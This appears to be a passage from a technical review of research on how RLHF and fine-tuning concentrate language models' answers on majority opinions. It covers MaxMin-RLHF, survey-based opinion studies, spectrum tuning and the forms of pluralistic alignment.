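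To reproduce the raters' split, Xiao and colleagues look for a term R(π) to add to the reward so that the best policy is proportional to e^r. At the optimum of the new objective, r + R + πR′ must be the same for every answer. Matching the raters also requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Together these give

R + πR′ = −log π + constant

and the solution is R = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's answers, −log π is the entropy, so the objective becomes expected reward plus entropy with a weight of exactly 1.

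Applying this directly produced gibberish, because the entropy term spreads probability over a vast number of meaningless texts. The perplexity of a small model, OPT-1.3B, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model chooses among at each step. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only for answers to which the reference model gives a high enough probability, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

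With β = 1, this lowered the average KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For comparison, a policy that gave X 99% of the time when raters preferred it 60–40 would score 0.46, so the Llama model was still far from matching its reward model. Like MARA, the method counts texts instead of views, so if Y had twice as many phrasings as X, exact matching would give X only 43% of the probability, although 60% of raters prefer it.

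### One reward for a divided population

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, object to an earlier step in RLHF, fitting a single reward to everybody's choices. A 60–40 split between X and Y could come from raters who each choose X 60% of the time, or from one group that always prefers X and a smaller group that always prefers Y. The pooled comparisons look the same, so the reward gap is 0.405 in both cases, but in the divided population it doesn't describe any rater's preferences.

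They prove that the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those of a group's own reward is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent each answer. Small and distinctive groups therefore fare worst.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different tastes, and a reward model was trained on their choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

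The remedy sorts raters into groups according to which of several reward models best predicts their choices, then refits each reward model to its group and repeats. The policy then trains on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In a test on one pair of groups, the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's answers 57.5% of the time by one group's standard and 60% by the other's. Training on a single reward from the ten-to-one data gave win rates of 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

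Maximising the reward of the worst-off group protects minorities without restoring a spread of opinion. In an experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a single text can satisfy both. If two views, X and Y, exclude each other, and each group values its own view at 1 and the other at 0, the worst-off group does best when the model expresses each view half the time. The split would be the same whether the smaller group made up 40% of the population or 1%.

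### What the first surveys found

Fine-tuning can change a model's survey answers by shifting which view the model favours, shrinking the spread of answers around that view, or making the model refuse or hedge. The target formula directly predicts only the loss of spread. It can also produce a shift when raters disagree with the reference model, but the direction depends on who the raters are.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters with the responses of the whole population and of 60 demographic groups. Among five ideological groups, OpenAI's base model davinci was closest to moderates, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was closest to liberals. But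 text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from all five groups, including liberals. It typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99. Refusals explain little of this, since models trained with human feedback refused as rarely as 1–2% of the time.

The study's main score doesn't distinguish a shift in opinion from a loss of spread. It is based on how far probability must move along an ordered scale to turn the model's distribution of answers into people's, and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose people choose four ordered options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that always picks the most popular option scores 0.67, and so does a model that reverses the percentages. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared the models with an artificially sharpened version of each group's opinions as well. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened views of liberals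 and moderates, so it had both shifted and narrowed.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on 2,556 questions from international surveys. Anthropic had trained the model with RLHF and a set of written principles. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched, which suggests that the shift didn't simply grow with training in this case. The study didn't include a base model, so it can't show how narrow the answers already were before fine-tuning.

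*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) made that comparison using the same international questions. It measured Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. The entropy of the models' answers also fell.

### Evidence from newer models

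*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tracks how the spread of models' answers shrank from stage to stage. The models were given descriptions of individual people in 12 countries, each about 60 words long, and predicted how each person answered six questions from the World Values Survey. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' answers as a fraction of that of the human answers, within each country and question.

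| Model and training | Spread relative to people | Exact predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.22 | 50.3 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 51.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 0.64 | 49.7 |
| Tülu 3, after RLVR | 0.60 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before survey training | 0.73 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, supervised training on survey answers | 0.68 | 52.9 |
| Qwen, DPO on survey answers | 0.62 | 53.0 |
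| Qwen, GRPO rewarding popular answers | 0.21 | 47.5 |

The last row is close to a direct test of majority amplification. The reward for an answer was the share of people in the same country who chose it. If 60% choose X, always answering X gives an average reward of 0.60, while copying the 60–40 split gives 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Training on this reward reduced the spread to 0.21, while supervised training on individual answers barely reduced it.

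But the drop from 1.22 to 0.59 in the Llama family came during supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to amplify. Most of the loss in the Think version of Olmo 3 came at the same stage. The Llama base model had about the same relative spread in five Western countries as in the other seven, but after supervised fine-tuning the spread was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. Qwen models showed little or no such gap, so fine-tuning doesn't inevitably produce one.

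A low spread is partly a result of the task. Ziaei used each model's single most likely answer, so any spread had to come from differences between the descriptions. Even an ideal predictor would keep only about 0.31 under those conditions, because a short description can't explain all of a person's opinions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found a similar loss in random forests, a standard statistical method, which kept 0.72 of the human variance, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for language models.

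Sampling gives clearer evidence of narrowing. Ziaei trained the Tülu model further on the survey with DPO, then raised the temperature from 0 to 1. Only 3.7% of its answers changed, so it must have put nearly all its probability on one answer for most people.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have information about how human opinion divides without reproducing that division in its answers. The study used 59 Pew questions about economics and three pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In one test, models played an interviewee and answered in their own words, and a judge model matched each answer to a survey option. In the other, models directly estimated the percentage of people choosing each option. The error below is the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution.

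| Model | Error when playing interviewees | Error when estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, fine-tuned | 0.427 | 0.185 |

Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.271, so the base models were hardly accurate by this measure. They did better on a measure that gives partial credit for nearby options.

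The fine-tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twofold, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Sharpening could explain the exaggeration. If 60% of one group and 40% of another choose X, squaring each group's shares and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 69% and 31%. Each group becomes more uniform, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 38.

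### Training for a spread of opinion

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reproduce distributions, using data from more than 40 sources, including survey responses and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions, in random order. The model learns to predict each output, with no reward for the most popular one. This amounts to a forward-KL fit to the distribution of people's answers.

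The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between models' answers and human answers to international survey questions that were not in the training data. The Roadmap paper reports Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, so the earlier rise for Llama 2 13B corresponds to a rise in divergence from roughly 0.14 to 0.28.

| Model | Base | Standard fine-tuning | Spectrum tuning |
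|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Sorensen and colleagues report that standard fine-tuning worsened the match on every task, but their figures show one exception in 21 comparisons. The exception is Llama's predictions of random draws from an urn, a task that doesn't involve opinions. Spectrum tuning improved on the base model in 10 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one.

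Spectrum tuning worked equally well on average when it started from the standard fine-tuned models, so the spread they had lost was recoverable. However, spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than standard fine-tuned ones on ordinary tests of ability.

Another approach is to collect better comparisons. If both candidate answers express view X, people's choices between them can't show that anyone prefers view Y. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset whose candidate answers were sampled in a way that makes them differ. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Such data can show that people disagree, and about what. But if a developer then fits one reward to everybody and trains with β = 0.1, a view that 60% of people prefer will still appear in about 98% of the model's answers.

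### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the loss of diversity is largely an illusion. They say the aligned model combines the useful views that the base model spreads across different answers into a single longer answer, so its samples look alike even though each contains more views than a base model's answer.

They tested this by sampling five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. GPT-4 classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. The base version of Llama 2 7B mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version answered "both" much more often. The chat model's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and took the same position more consistently from sample to sample. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, the content found only in the base model's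 answers tended to be unhelpful.

Majority amplification can produce this result too. Suppose 60% of raters support X and 40% support Y, and everyone prefers a balanced answer to one for the opposing side. If all raters still like an answer for their own side best, the answer for X gets the highest reward. But the balanced answer gets the highest reward once more than a sixth of X's supporters prefer it to the answer for X. If a third of them do, and the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the target at β = 0.1 gives the balanced answer about 93% of the time. Amplification concentrates the policy on one answer, and the raters' preferences determine whether that answer is one-sided or balanced.

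The evidence that little of value disappears is weaker. GPT-4, itself an aligned model, judged what was helpful, and it may have rated unusual opinions too low. The "both" label doesn't show whether an answer treats the two sides fairly or leaves out a third. Some questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, also have little to balance. The comparison of views covers only one small model family from 2023.

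Still, forced-choice surveys can't detect this kind of answer. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, their model put 67.3% probability on "depends on the situation". In its written reply, it added that it had no personal beliefs and that morality depends on context. Without that option, the model would have had to take a position, and the survey would have recorded a confident opinion. The order and labels of the options can also affect the result, although Santurkar and colleagues' findings held up when they changed the order.

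The interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues avoid both problems, because the models answered in their own words without seeing any options. The fine-tuned models' answers were still too alike. Lake and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for this, because a model impersonating an interviewee is supposed to give one person's opinion. Their explanation fits a chatbot's ordinary answers better.

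### Whether a model should mirror a population

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. A model with distributional pluralism expresses each view as often as a chosen population does. One with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer, and one with steerable pluralism adopts a perspective on request. These aims can conflict, since a model that presents both sides every time does not vary its answers as a divided population would.

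Mirroring the distribution of people's opinions makes sense for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to advise someone, because a person who asks once would get one answer or another by chance. It would also repeat harmful views in proportion to their popularity. One of Ziaei's questions asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The most accurate model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. That prediction is wrong as a simulation of Kenyans, but few people would want a chatbot to copy the real distribution when it gives its own answer.

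Presenting several views therefore seems the better default for most contested questions put to an assistant. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system had to combine the outputs of several community-specific models. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state whose judgments define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

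Letting users choose a perspective partly avoids that decision, but the model may return a stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the probability it gave to "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%. About 31% of Russians surveyed gave that answer, roughly the same share as Americans.
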